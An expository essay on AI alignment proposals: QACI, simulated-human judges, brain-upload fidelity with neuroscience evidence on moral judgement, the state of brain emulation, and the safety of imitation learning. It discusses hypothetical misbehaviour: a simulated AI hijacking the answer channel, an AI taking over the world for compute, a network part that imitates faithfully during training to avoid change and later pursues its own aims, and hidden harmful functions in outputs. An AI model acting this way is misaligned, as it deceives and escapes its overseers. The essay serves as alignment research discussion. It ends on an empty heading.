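One reader raised several objections to the scheme, some of them about its length. Somewhere in a chain of millions of days, a truck hits Cindy while she is out walking, and she never sends her answer. On another day, she drops a coffee cup on the keyboard, and the AI treats the resulting gibberish as a formula.

Rare accidents add up quickly. If each step has a chance p of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

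1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a one-in-a-million chance per step and a million steps, this comes to about 63%.

The standard remedy is to repeat each step. Suppose three independent copies of Cindy work on every step and the majority decides. A step then fails only if at least two copies fail, which happens with a probability of about 3p², or three in a trillion. Over a million steps, the chance of any failure falls from 63% to about three in a million.

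That result depends heavily on the copies failing independently. Suppose that a tenth of the original risk comes from something all three copies share, such as a mistake that Cindy always makes when she reads a certain kind of argument. All three copies then fail together, so voting does not reduce this risk, and neither would adding more copies of Cindy. The shared risk is one in ten million per step, which gives a failure chance of about 9.5% over a million steps. That is still much lower than 63%, but it is roughly 30,000 times the risk that fully independent copies would leave.

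Copies in QACI share more than copies usually would, because all of Cindy's days start from the same moment. If a pipe above her desk is due to burst at three o'clock, it will burst in every one of them. The designers will know about the pipe because they will have watched the real day go by. But they can't know about the truck, because a Cindy who receives a different file may go for her walk at a different time. Voting among exact copies could also be pointless, because if Cindy gets the same file on the same morning and nothing is left to chance, she will write the same answer each time.

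Leake's own proposal partly avoids this problem. At each step, the definition would put 1,000 slightly different versions of the question to 1,000 Cindys. A neural network would then discard garbled or missing answers and pass on the rest, so that only the first step relied on a small number of Cindys. This should handle trucks and coffee cups well, since they are unlikely to affect many of the thousand at once. But the network is another component that has to work at every step, and if it tended to discard unusual but correct answers, it would do so a million times.

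Leake admitted that the thousand Cindys might not help against a bad idea. If one of them writes a persuasive but mistaken argument that only a single thing in life has value, most of the other 999 will probably accept it for the same reasons, because they are all the same person. The chance of being hit by a truck is the same every day, but a persuasive idea may have spread to many of the files by the thousandth day. Leake's only answer was that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

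Leake was no more confident about a dangerous AI inside the simulation. The reader's example was a rival developer in Cindy's simulated world who builds an AI that cares only about making paperclips. This AI realises it is in a simulation, takes over the channel for Cindy's answer and tells the AI outside to make as many paperclips as possible. Leake agreed that this was possible and said she had to hope it did not happen on any of the simulated days. She considered having a thousand Cindys check each other's work, but decided this probably would not help because the paperclip AI could hack them too.

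The short interval gives some protection. Every chain goes back to the same morning, so a rival has only one day to finish building such an AI, however many days Cindy uses in total. Two of Leake's suggested extensions would weaken this protection. Longer intervals would give rivals more time, and a powerful calculator would let Cindy accidentally build the dangerous AI herself. Insulation doesn't help in either case, because it only stops the outside AI from getting in and doesn't control what the people inside build.

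### A single attempt

In an exchange about whether anyone can control advanced AI, Leake said she would not describe plans like QACI as involving "detection and correction" of faults. In these plans, the designers write the whole goal in advance and then build an AI that pursues it. That AI takes one action, which will probably be to launch a second, sturdier AI.

Any correction therefore has to come from within the definition. Letting Cindy's answers refer to further answers helps, because later Cindys can fix earlier ones' mistakes if they notice them. But if the definition has picked out someone else, the chain contains no Cindy to notice the mistake.

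Orthogonal wanted a goal that is "eventually aligned", or safe to pursue from some point onwards, however capable the AI becomes. The group thought this better than pointing the AI at a human concept it has learned, because the concept may change or break down as the AI learns more. The designers must then make sure the AI has passed the safe point before they launch it.

Readers disagreed about what an AI would do while it was still unsure what Cindy wanted. In Leake's story, the AI very carefully takes over the world to get the computing power it needs to find out. One reader asked why anyone should expect it to be careful. Leake answered that the AI could guess that Cindy would dislike damage, whatever else she turned out to want, much as Christiano had argued about torture. Another commenter, who had come to think the scheme could work, worried instead that the AI might do nothing forever,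 because everything depended on an answer it could not yet work out.

In 2023, Leake's *Orthogonal* announced a European non-profit of the same name with QACI as its main line of research, and expected significant progress within months to years. The group wrote in a statement of its plans that everyone would still die most of the time, and that the plan would succeed in at most half of possible futures, perhaps at most a tenth. It still considered the plan the best chance available. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a survey of the field, listed QACI among the research programmes that had published something that year. Its compilers spent only about an hour on each entry, so the listing is not evidence that the research was succeeding.

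Leake and Persson believed that their formal version included most of the critical details. They left some pieces open, including the rule for combining the candidates' verdicts. For that rule, they were considering a form of bargaining that would make it harder for one candidate to threaten another. Their mathematics describes the AI only as a program that guesses which action would score highest.

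## How accurately a brain would have to be copied

Leake's question-answer scheme does not need an upload, but her earlier scheme and Christiano's definition probably would. Anyone planning a project that depends on an upload would need to know how accurate the copy has to be.

An exact copy is impossible. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, points out that the brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, so a tiny difference between two brains will grow until they are doing different things. A difference that doubled every second, for example, would be about a billion times larger after half a minute. Every simulation rounds its numbers somewhere, so even one based on a perfect scan would soon diverge from the original brain.

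Real people aren't exactly repeatable either. If Anna could live the same day twice, with one molecule out of place the second time, she might think of different things and write different sentences. Designers can hope for a simulation that tends to reach the same judgements as she does, though its thoughts differ in detail. Similarly, a climate model can accurately predict how wet Aprils usually are, even though it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next April.

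### Which differences are acceptable

Yudkowsky considers an AI that carries out limited jobs for its operators, who ask it to scan a human brain and run a simulation that is not "crazy or psychotic". He calls the simulation adequate if using it produces nearly as much expected value as using the real brain would. In symbols:

|V(D) − V(S)| ≤ ε

Here D is the real process, such as a person thinking about a problem for ten years, and S is its simulation. V is the value the operators can expect from using either, and ε is a small difference in V that they are willing to accept.

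This definition depends on V, so the operators must know what they value before they can say whether a copy is adequate. If they want the upload to design a water filter, they can test the filter. But the task of H, the simulated person in Christiano's definition, is to work out what is good, and the operators would need at least part of her answer to judge whether they had copied her well enough to trust that answer.

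Saying that the copy should preserve what the brain computes does not specify which errors matter. Yudkowsky notes that a brain can be seen as computing whether its synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, have activated an odd or even number of times. Nobody would mind if an upload got this wrong, but people would mind a great deal if it lost its capacity for sympathy. That preference comes from human values, and an AI could not find it by examining the brain as a physical object.

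He therefore hopes for a simpler standard, which he calls faithful simulation. It would rule out the changes that turn someone into a psychopath, along with many changes that nobody would care about, and an AI could apply it without having to tell the two kinds apart. The standard would still have to allow some simplification, because a simulation that tracked every quark would run too slowly to be useful.

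Yudkowsky would prefer the AI to check small pieces of brain, from single neurons up to perhaps two interacting cortical columns, which are small blocks of the brain's outer layer. Checking whole brains could mean creating millions of simulated people and ending each one after ten seconds. In a comment, Christiano suggested judging the whole model by its behaviour, using a second program that tries to tell it from the original.

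### Small errors that lean one way

Checking small pieces of a simulated brain can miss slight errors that add up across the whole brain. Yudkowsky gives the example of serotonin, a chemical that neurons use as a signal. If some simulated synapses release slightly too much serotonin and others slightly too little, with no pattern, the errors mostly cancel, but they accumulate if every synapse releases slightly too much.

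Let d be the size of the error at each synapse, and take 10^14 as a round figure for the number of synapses in a human brain. Independent random errors have a typical total of the square root of that number times d:

√(10^14) × d = 10^7 d

Errors that all go in the same direction have a total of

10^14 × d = 10^14 d

which is ten million times as large. If d is a thousandth of what a synapse normally releases, the random errors change the brain's total serotonin by about one part in ten billion, and the systematic errors change it by one part in a thousand. Yet an inspector who looked at any single synapse would find an error of the same size in both simulations.

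Yudkowsky gives the example of a disturbance as small as one phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material. A test of one neuron would miss it because the normal thermal motion of the tissue would hide it. He warns that many such disturbances might still have a large combined effect if they all pointed the same way.

Engineers could look for a lean by averaging over many synapses. If they compared a million simulated synapses with real ones, the average would be accurate to about d/1,000. They could miss a lean of half that size, which over the whole brain would add up to about 5,000 times the total from random errors. But if d is a thousandth of normal release, this lean would change the brain's serotonin by only one part in two million, which seems too small to matter. So engineers can probably control a lean in any quantity they know about and can measure.

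Nobody can measure every synapse in a living brain, so modellers measure a few of each type and apply the results to the rest. This creates a more serious problem, because all synapses of one type then share the same error. With k types of equal size and independent errors between types, the typical total error is 10^14 d/√k. Even with 10,000 types, the total is 10^12 d, which is 100,000 times the figure for fully independent errors.

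Things other than the total could also matter. An upload with too much serotonin in one region and too little in another might have the right total but still behave strangely.

### Whether fragile minds are harder to copy

A critic of Christiano's definition and of coherent extrapolated volition thought that very small changes could ruin a copy of a brain. Both proposals, the critic said, assume that specifying and simulating a human-like mind is easier than teaching an AI human values directly. The critic doubted this because a little magnetic tampering with the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions, could turn someone into a would-be serial killer, and a small dose of LSD could convince them that they could fly. If such small physical changes can transform a person, the simplest description of a brain that still behaves like the original may be at least as hard to get right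 as the values themselves.

Christiano drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that fragility would make Anna easier to specify. If a slightly wrong model of her makes bad predictions, observations of her will quickly eliminate it. Another participant had remarked that a computer also malfunctions if someone randomly changes bits in its memory. Christiano thought this had little bearing on how hard a computer is to predict, unless somebody expects the bits to change.

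He also thought that designers should use a description of a mind only to point to something more robust, such as an instruction to do what people want and to ask them when the time comes, rather than to define values through the description itself. This would reduce the accuracy needed if there are real people to ask. If the people being asked are simulated, as in his 2012 definition, they still have to be good enough copies to give the right answer.

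His main reply works best for faults that show up everywhere. A narrower fault could go unnoticed until something depends on the damaged part, just as a dead piano key goes unnoticed until a piece calls for that note. Whether damage to a mind tends to be widespread or narrow in its effects is partly a question for experiment, and psychologists and neuroscientists have studied what happens to moral judgement when the brain changes.

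### Damage that shows only in hard cases

People need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, for normal social emotions such as guilt and compassion. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides in adulthood. The comparison groups were 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Everyone read 50 hypothetical scenarios and answered yes or no to a proposed action in each.

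Eighteen scenarios had no moral content, and 11 involved less direct harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these. The other 21 scenarios involved more personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Eight of the 21 were easy, in that the comparison groups agreed almost perfectly. For instance, both the comparison participants and the six patients refused to abandon a baby merely to avoid the burden of caring for it.

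The remaining 13 scenarios involved a direct and upsetting harm that would bring a greater benefit to others, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. The patients' odds of saying yes to these were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If half of healthy people would say yes to a dilemma, an odds ratio of 4.7 means that about 82% of the patients would. Six patients are too few to estimate the size of the effect with any precision, but a higher proportion of them said yes on each of the 13 dilemmas.

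An upload with the same fault would probably have passed a test made up of the other 37 scenarios. A conversation might not have exposed it either, because the patients' general intelligence and their knowledge of social and moral rules were largely intact. The patients' answers did reveal the damage, which partly supports Christiano, but the researchers already suspected which kind of question to ask.

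H would have to answer the same kind of questions that revealed the patients' abnormal judgment. An AI that can reshape the world will often have to choose whether to harm some people to benefit a larger number. A small shift in H's willingness to make that trade could affect a very large number of people, even if her opinions on everything else were normal.

Damage elsewhere can push judgement in the opposite direction. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form memories. These patients approved of harming one person for the greater good significantly less often than comparison participants, and showed more emotional arousal during the task. An engineer who knew only that a copy's emotional circuits were slightly wrong could not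 predict which way its moral judgements would shift.

If a copy of Anna had the same damage as the patients Koenigs and colleagues studied, the damage would be a copying error, because Anna would not have given the answers they gave. Some philosophers would say the patients' answers were better, and a utilitarian, who judges actions by their total benefit, might even prefer the damaged copy. Whether to correct the error or welcome it is a value judgement of the kind Yudkowsky described.

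In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, although accepting would leave them better off. The damage therefore doesn't simply make people more calculating. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to poorly controlled anger when somebody provokes the patients directly. The game uses real money, whereas the dilemmas were imaginary, and nobody knows what the patients would have done in real ones.

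### A drug that changes serotonin

The closest experiment to Yudkowsky's serotonin example used citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin's effect by slowing its removal from synapses. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010) reports the experiment, which was done on healthy volunteers. According to NEJM Clinician, a medical summary service, 24 people each took citalopram, a placebo and atomoxetine at different times. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which treatment was which. Atomoxetine acts on a different signalling chemical.

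Citalopram made the volunteers more averse to personally harming others, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. Crockett and colleagues also found a stronger effect in people who scored high on empathy. The same chemical change would affect one person's upload more than another's, so engineers would have to test more than one volunteer to determine how much serotonin error is tolerable.

These results support the general form of Yudkowsky's worry, because a change that acts on serotonin throughout the brain shifted moral judgement in a consistent direction. However, more serotonin made people more reluctant to do harm, so an upload that released slightly too much might become overcautious and refuse trade-offs that Anna would accept. Too little might have the reverse effect. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, a review of research on such chemicals, describes experiments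 in which lowering serotonin made people reject more offers in the ultimatum game.

None of these volunteers became a psychopath, and the drug's effect on serotonin is much larger than the tiny skew Yudkowsky had in mind. *NORMAL HUMAN VARIATION*, an article on whether drugs can improve people morally, also warns against reading too much into the citalopram result. The dilemmas concerned harm to innocent people and often had no agreed answer, so it would be rash to conclude that the drug would stop someone from tackling a hijacker on a plane, which nearly everyone agrees is right.

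### What magnets can do

Researchers have changed moral judgements with magnets, but far less dramatically than the critic suggested. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2010), Young, Camprodon and colleagues targeted an area that people use to think about what others believe and intend. This area is at the brain's surface, above and behind the right ear, while the amygdala is deep inside. A magnetic field at the scalp creates weak electric currents that temporarily stop nearby neurons from firing normally.

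Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* describes two experiments, the first with eight people and the second with 12. The first group had 25 minutes of stimulation and then rated actions from 1, absolutely forbidden, to 7, absolutely permissible. The second group received half-second bursts at the moment of judgement. In one scenario, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe, but she gets across unharmed. With the area disrupted, participants in both experiments rated such failed attempts at harm as more permissible. Stimulating a nearby region had almost no effect.

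Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, said the procedure "just biases" people's moral judgements and does not completely reverse them, according to MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets*. Participants gave somewhat less weight to intentions for a short time, but none acquired a wish to kill. Later results differ in the details. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues note in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (2016) that stimulating this area sometimes affects mainly judgements of failed attempts and sometimes mainly judgements of accidents.

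The critic had also argued that amygdala damage is common among serial killers. Another participant pointed out that this does not show that most people with such damage become killers. The critic later conceded that the magnet example might be wrong, but said that seizures or a small tumour would illustrate the same general point. Another commenter agreed that damage to certain networks can have extreme consequences, but added that scientists are still very bad at predicting how a known injury will affect a particular person.

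The experiments therefore give the critic only limited support. Patients who lost a whole region of the brain still made most judgements as before, so a small fault need not ruin a mind. But specific changes shift specific judgements, and people with such changes can still seem normal. The effects of drugs and magnets in the laboratory wore off, whereas a fault in an upload would influence H for as long as the simulation ran.

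### Different circuits that produce the same rhythm

Christiano's reply also assumes that a wrong model will behave differently from the right one. In 2004, the neuroscientists Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder found that this assumption can be false even for a very small circuit. They simulated the neurons that drive a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, and varied the strength of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells. Many quite different settings produced almost the same rhythm, so a recording of the rhythm would not be enough to identify the settings.

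Later work on these circuits showed that such look-alikes can diverge under stress. When the temperature rises above a comfortable level, for example, one may keep the rhythm while the other loses it. In an upload, this would be an extrapolation error. A copy of Anna might match every recording of her ordinary life but act differently than she would when left alone with an unlimited computer.

Builders of brain models face the same ambiguity. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that recordings made by only watching a brain often fit more than one set of model settings. They want more experiments that interfere with the brain, for example by switching on one neuron with light and recording how the others respond. Researchers did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and found that signals often travelled differently from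 what the wiring suggested, because neurons also communicate by chemicals released outside their synapses.

### What emulations have reproduced so far

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" only if it produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs, such as a language model trained on someone's diary, is a simulation in their terms. They define accuracy separately, as how well a model's predictions match the living animal, so an emulation can still be inaccurate.

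To build one, scientists need a map of the brain's wiring and recordings of its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues summarise how much of each exists:

| Animal | Wiring mapped down to single synapses | Neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain scanned, with tracing and checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
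| Fruit fly | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million, roughly 1% of the brain |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in medical patients |

No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to see each cell's individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

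The worm ought to be the easiest case, since it is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. Scientists published its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that can crawl, and its developers compare the movements with tracking data from live worms. Researchers have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the gates that control a neuron's electrical activity, so the modellers borrowed some values from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. The model does not yet find food by smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn.

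BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, connects brain, body and surroundings in both directions and covers 136 neurons. It matched live worms well in the electrical responses of five individual neurons, in which neurons tended to be active together, and in the zigzag path a worm takes towards a chemical it likes, but most of the worm's behaviour remains untested. Its builders set the properties of the other neurons by grouping them with the five they had measured, so an error in one of the five could spread to its whole group. They set the properties of the connections by searching for values that reproduced the recorded activity, and the crab and lobster results suggest that other values might have reproduced it equally well.

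No worm simulation includes neuropeptides, a large family of signalling chemicals that worms depend on heavily. The original wiring diagram combines data from five animals, including a larva and a male, so it doesn't describe any single worm. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much these differences matter. A composite may be good enough for studying worms in general, but Anna's upload would have to preserve whatever makes her judgement different from other people's. Worms are too alike for scientists to learn much from them about how individual character arises.

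In early March 2026, the startup Eon Systems appeared to claim that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a virtual body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the company's video, in which the fly walks around a sandpit looking for pieces of banana and sometimes stops to groom itself.

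The model does use real wiring data, and Futurism reported that earlier research on the brain model had predicted the fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The passage Futurism quotes from that research contains a narrower claim. When the researchers activated taste neurons in the model, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The comparison is with living flies, but it covers only a small part of what they do.

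Critics asked how the brain model controlled the body, since it seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* also asked whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the activity pattern that tracks which way a fly is facing. Eon later explained that it had combined existing models, including a simulated fly body made by another laboratory. A body model that can already walk can make a crude brain model look convincing, so a lifelike video is weak evidence that the brain model is accurate.

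Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who leads the Brain Preservation Foundation and had privately advised Eon, said he had told the company not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and measures of success. Both want uploading to work, so their objections are harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea.

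No model of a mouse brain is yet good enough to make a comparable claim plausible. Researchers have built detailed models of small pieces of mouse cortex, but they let an algorithm infer many of the connections. Some teams have simulated about as many neurons as a human brain has, mainly to test whether their computers could handle it. These simulations used highly simplified neurons and did not copy any particular person's brain.

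Cost is one obstacle. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse's 70 million neurons and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Schons, say that newer AI tools have cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that a human emulation is probably still a few decades away.

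Even a complete map of Anna's wiring would leave out much of what the moral judgement experiments suggest is important. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing maps, show where synapses are but very little about which chemicals they use or how strongly the receiving cells respond. Engineers would have to infer those properties, probably by type of cell, which is how shared errors arise. Newer methods that expand the tissue before imaging it can preserve chemical labels, but nobody has yet used them to map a whole mammalian brain in enough detail to trace every connection.

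The mapping also destroys the brain. Technicians have to preserve it chemically after death and, in the standard method, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They could not ask Anna later why her upload had given a strange answer. Any record of her own judgements would have to be made before the scan, when nobody would know which questions the upload would get wrong.

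## Copies of people learned from their behaviour

Designers who cannot scan a person's brain can record what the person says and does, and train a network to imitate it, a method called imitation learning. The network could then be the judge in place of an upload. The person would survive the process, and so could check the network's answers.

In 2025, the alignment researcher Cole Wyeth argued that something like this may be essentially the only way to align a powerful AI with anybody. He reasoned that if engineers scanned his brain and ran the copy faster than the original, the copy would be more capable than he is and would still want much the same things. He said he would not exploit a copy of himself, and did not expect to scheme against his original if he were the copy.

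### Whether a copy is enough, and whether anything else is

Wyeth divided his view into four claims:

- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even act purely for what the original wanted before the upload, with no special concern for its own welfare.
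- Weak upload necessity: in practice, it is very difficult to build a smarter agent that is aligned with a typical person unless the agent contains an emulation of that person, whether or not its builders intended one.
- Strong upload necessity: it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation.

Wyeth was confident of weak sufficiency, and thought strong sufficiency roughly true of some people but not of others. He thought there was a decent chance that strong necessity holds for nearly everyone. His main reason was that a person's values may be about as complicated as their mind, so working them out exactly would require running the mind. Values also refer to the person who has them. Wyeth, for example, wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if something else solved them.

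If he is right, an AI that gradually learns what its user wants is a partly finished upload, and it has to accept correction until it is complete because a half-finished copy might do something disastrous. Wyeth's copy would be the AI itself rather than a judge the AI consults. Weak sufficiency would not be enough for a judge, because a simulated Anna who cared only a little about the original could still favour herself.

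Wyeth's method starts with recordings of the person's brain activity as well as their actions, because the recordings make the actions much easier to predict. However, a network with up-to-date recordings could read off a decision the person had just made instead of computing it. The trainers would therefore supply older and older recordings until the network had to compute the decision itself. Wyeth would train this network from scratch, since a large existing model might start out much smarter than the person. He thought the biggest obstacle was that the network would also have to learn to predict the person's surroundings unless the trainers controlled them very carefully.

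Wyeth expected that even a good copy, if made only once, would drift away from the original person, so it would have to keep studying her to know what she currently wanted. One commenter said that he had likewise drifted from the person he was ten years earlier. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter thought this was mostly an illusion, since the later self is always the one endorsing the change.

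### Unfamiliar situations and philosophical mistakes

Wei Dai, who devised the hashed-brain example, questioned whether a learned copy would behave like the person in situations that the training did not cover. He said that machine learning has long had this problem and that he had not heard of much progress on it in theory or practice. Wyeth agreed that the problem is hard, but said that networks are rapidly getting better at it and that researchers are starting to understand why. Wyeth had no finished theory, and called for one that covers a network imitating someone who is also still learning.

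Dai's other objection would apply even to a perfect copy. People's wishes are often vague or contradictory, and there may be a correct way to turn them into definite preferences. If so, an emulation might be unable to find it, or might not care to look. In that case, a perfectly aligned successor to the person could not be an emulation, which is the reverse of strong necessity. Dai feared what people with mistaken values might do with the resources of whole galaxies, which is a worry about copied human errors, in the terms used for the widow's will.

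Wyeth replied that his plan was meant to stop AI from killing everyone, and that many people already fail to work out what they ought to want. He added that the first people copied could be chosen for their philosophical ability, and would have plenty of time to think once the immediate danger had passed. Dai pointed out that choosing people this way would create a political problem, because philosophical ability correlates with atheism, for example, and much of humanity would find those chosen unrepresentative. He considered carefully selected uploads somewhat acceptable, but preferred a long pause in AI development, partly because power might corrupt the uploads.

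Another commenter observed that some preachers in history seemed pleased that Hell existed, and that a faithful copy of the wrong person might build a Hell. Wyeth proposed copying more than ten people at first, and perhaps everyone in time, so that the other copies could restrain any that turned out to be evil. That protects against one bad copy, but much less against a mistake that most of the copies share.

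### Why an imitation might be safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitation of a human would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A program that took control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell from a real person. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this.

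Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the network taking over for its own purposes. In one, Yudkowsky argues that a network may need a part that decides what to think about in order to predict a person well, and that this part might try to seize the world's computers to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest account that fits everything it has observed is that its actions change nothing outside that calculation, so it is unlikely to take a more complicated account seriously.

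Yudkowsky also argued that a network able to imitate someone making plans must be able to plan, and might discover that controlling people is a good way to achieve almost anything. Cohen and Hutter regard a plan as only a calculation until something carries it out. For example, part of the network could work out which emails a person would send to order some computers without sending any.

A more elaborate worry is that a part of the network with its own aims might imitate the person faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then pursue those aims afterwards. During training, its only job would be to approve the output of whichever part was actually imitating the person. Cohen and Hutter say that this job takes no intelligence, and they expect training to replace the part with something simpler or more useful. They admit that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on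 how the network is built.

They also reply to three other objections. The first is that a network that learns from competent people might learn to pursue their goals optimally rather than as humans would. They reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. The second is that the network might imitate a human writing about a machine that conquers the world. In that case it will produce a story, because no human author knows a plan that would work. The third is that hypothetical beings might feed the network false data. They reply that a program that produces the data directly is simpler than one that simulates the beings first.

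The conclusion is deliberately narrow. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitation learners differently from systems trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, which they consider much more dangerous. Avoiding extinction is a low standard for a judge whose opinions will become an AI's goal, since an accurate copy of a cruel or foolish person would meet it. The argument also assumes that the imitation stays good in new situations, and Wyeth noted that Cohen and others were more pessimistic about this in a later paper. Wyeth suspects that imitation with very large networks is not safe by default.

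### When the imitation is inexact

Christiano proposed building a capable AI out of imitations. Trainers would make a program that imitates a person working for a short time, let many copies of it work together on harder problems, train another program to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky agrees in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique printed with Christiano's replies, that an exact imitation would be as safe as the person it imitates. He would trust some people, including Christiano, with enormous power.

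Copying a decent person exactly is valuable because it rules out hidden functions in the copy's work. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A decent person writing the program would not hide a transmitter in it, so neither would an exact copy of that person.

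Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows how quickly this protection disappears as the copy becomes less exact. That depends on how the copy is inexact. If the copy were the same person with an IQ five points lower, and the designers knew this for certain, the protection would be nearly as good. If its outputs were merely close to the person's by some numerical measure, a clever adversary could probably find small changes that do great harm. If people merely could not tell it from a human, it would give no protection against harms that people cannot detect.

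Yudkowsky's real disagreement with Cohen and Hutter is over their assumption that an extinction-causing imitation is easy to distinguish from a person. This is true once the imitation has taken over the world, but he is concerned with an earlier stage, when no examiner would notice the harmful part of an answer.

He also thinks that imitating someone is harder than outperforming them. It is harder to build a program that plays Go so much like the master Shusaku that a scholar could not tell them apart than to build one that beats him. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a human exactly would therefore have to be more capable than the human, and its designers would have to trust it before they could use it to get a trustworthy copy.

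Christiano largely accepts this, but says his plan does not rely on perfect imitation. He thinks an AI becomes dangerous because of particular pressures in its training, and that builders can try to leave those out. His imitations could make mistakes everywhere and be much less intelligent than the person, as long as they were not working towards a harmful end. He would use a smarter overseer to look for hidden side effects, and other techniques to find situations where a program is likely to fail. He agrees that these are hard problems, and says he would largely give up hope if someone convinced him that either was impossible to solve. A fixed judge needs more than this, because a mistake that is harmless in an assistant can be serious in the definition of an AI's goal.

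Wyeth's answer is to make the prediction task easier. The predictor might need to be cleverer than the person because giving the probability of everything a person might do next is harder than doing one of those things. The extra difficulty disappears if the next action is almost certain, which good enough brain recordings might make it. A straightforward simulation of the person would then predict as well as anything cleverer.

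### How mistakes accumulate

Part of Yudkowsky's question, how quickly a small inexactness becomes a large one, has a mathematical answer. Suppose a copy of Anna makes T decisions in a row, and in situations Anna would get herself into, its decisions differ from hers with an average probability of ε. If its mistakes didn't affect the situations it faced later, it would make about εT mistakes.

But a copy that answers one question differently must then deal with the results of its own answer. Anna was never in that situation, so the records do not cover it, and the copy may make another mistake that takes it further away. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for a simple copy therefore grows with the square of the length of the task:

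expected mistakes ≤ εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if they did not compound. In the worst case, all the risk falls on the first decision. The copy then has a 10% chance of getting that decision wrong, and if it does, it gets the other 99 wrong too. If the risk is spread evenly, the average is at most about 5 mistakes. At 1,000 decisions, the limit is 1,000 mistakes, so it rules nothing out.

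The remedy in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is to let the person correct the copy where it goes astray. The copy acts, and the person marks what they would have done in each situation it reached. The trainers add these answers to the records, train the copy again and repeat. The extra cost of using the copy is then at most about

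uεT

where u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is simply the number of disagreements with the person, u is 1 and the example gives 0.1. Here, ε is the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which may be higher than its error rate in Anna's. Ross and colleagues used the method to train programs that steered a car in a racing game and played Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

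Correction helps much less when a mistake is hard to undo. If nobody can recover from a wrong decision, u can be as large as T, and the total error can again grow with the square of T. Correction also requires the person to know what they would have done. A driver who sees a car drifting off the road can say which way to turn the wheel, but Anna cannot say what she would conclude after four hundred years alone with an unlimited computer. She therefore could not correct a copy of herself at the stage of Christiano's definition where drift matters most.

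### Why the square is not inevitable

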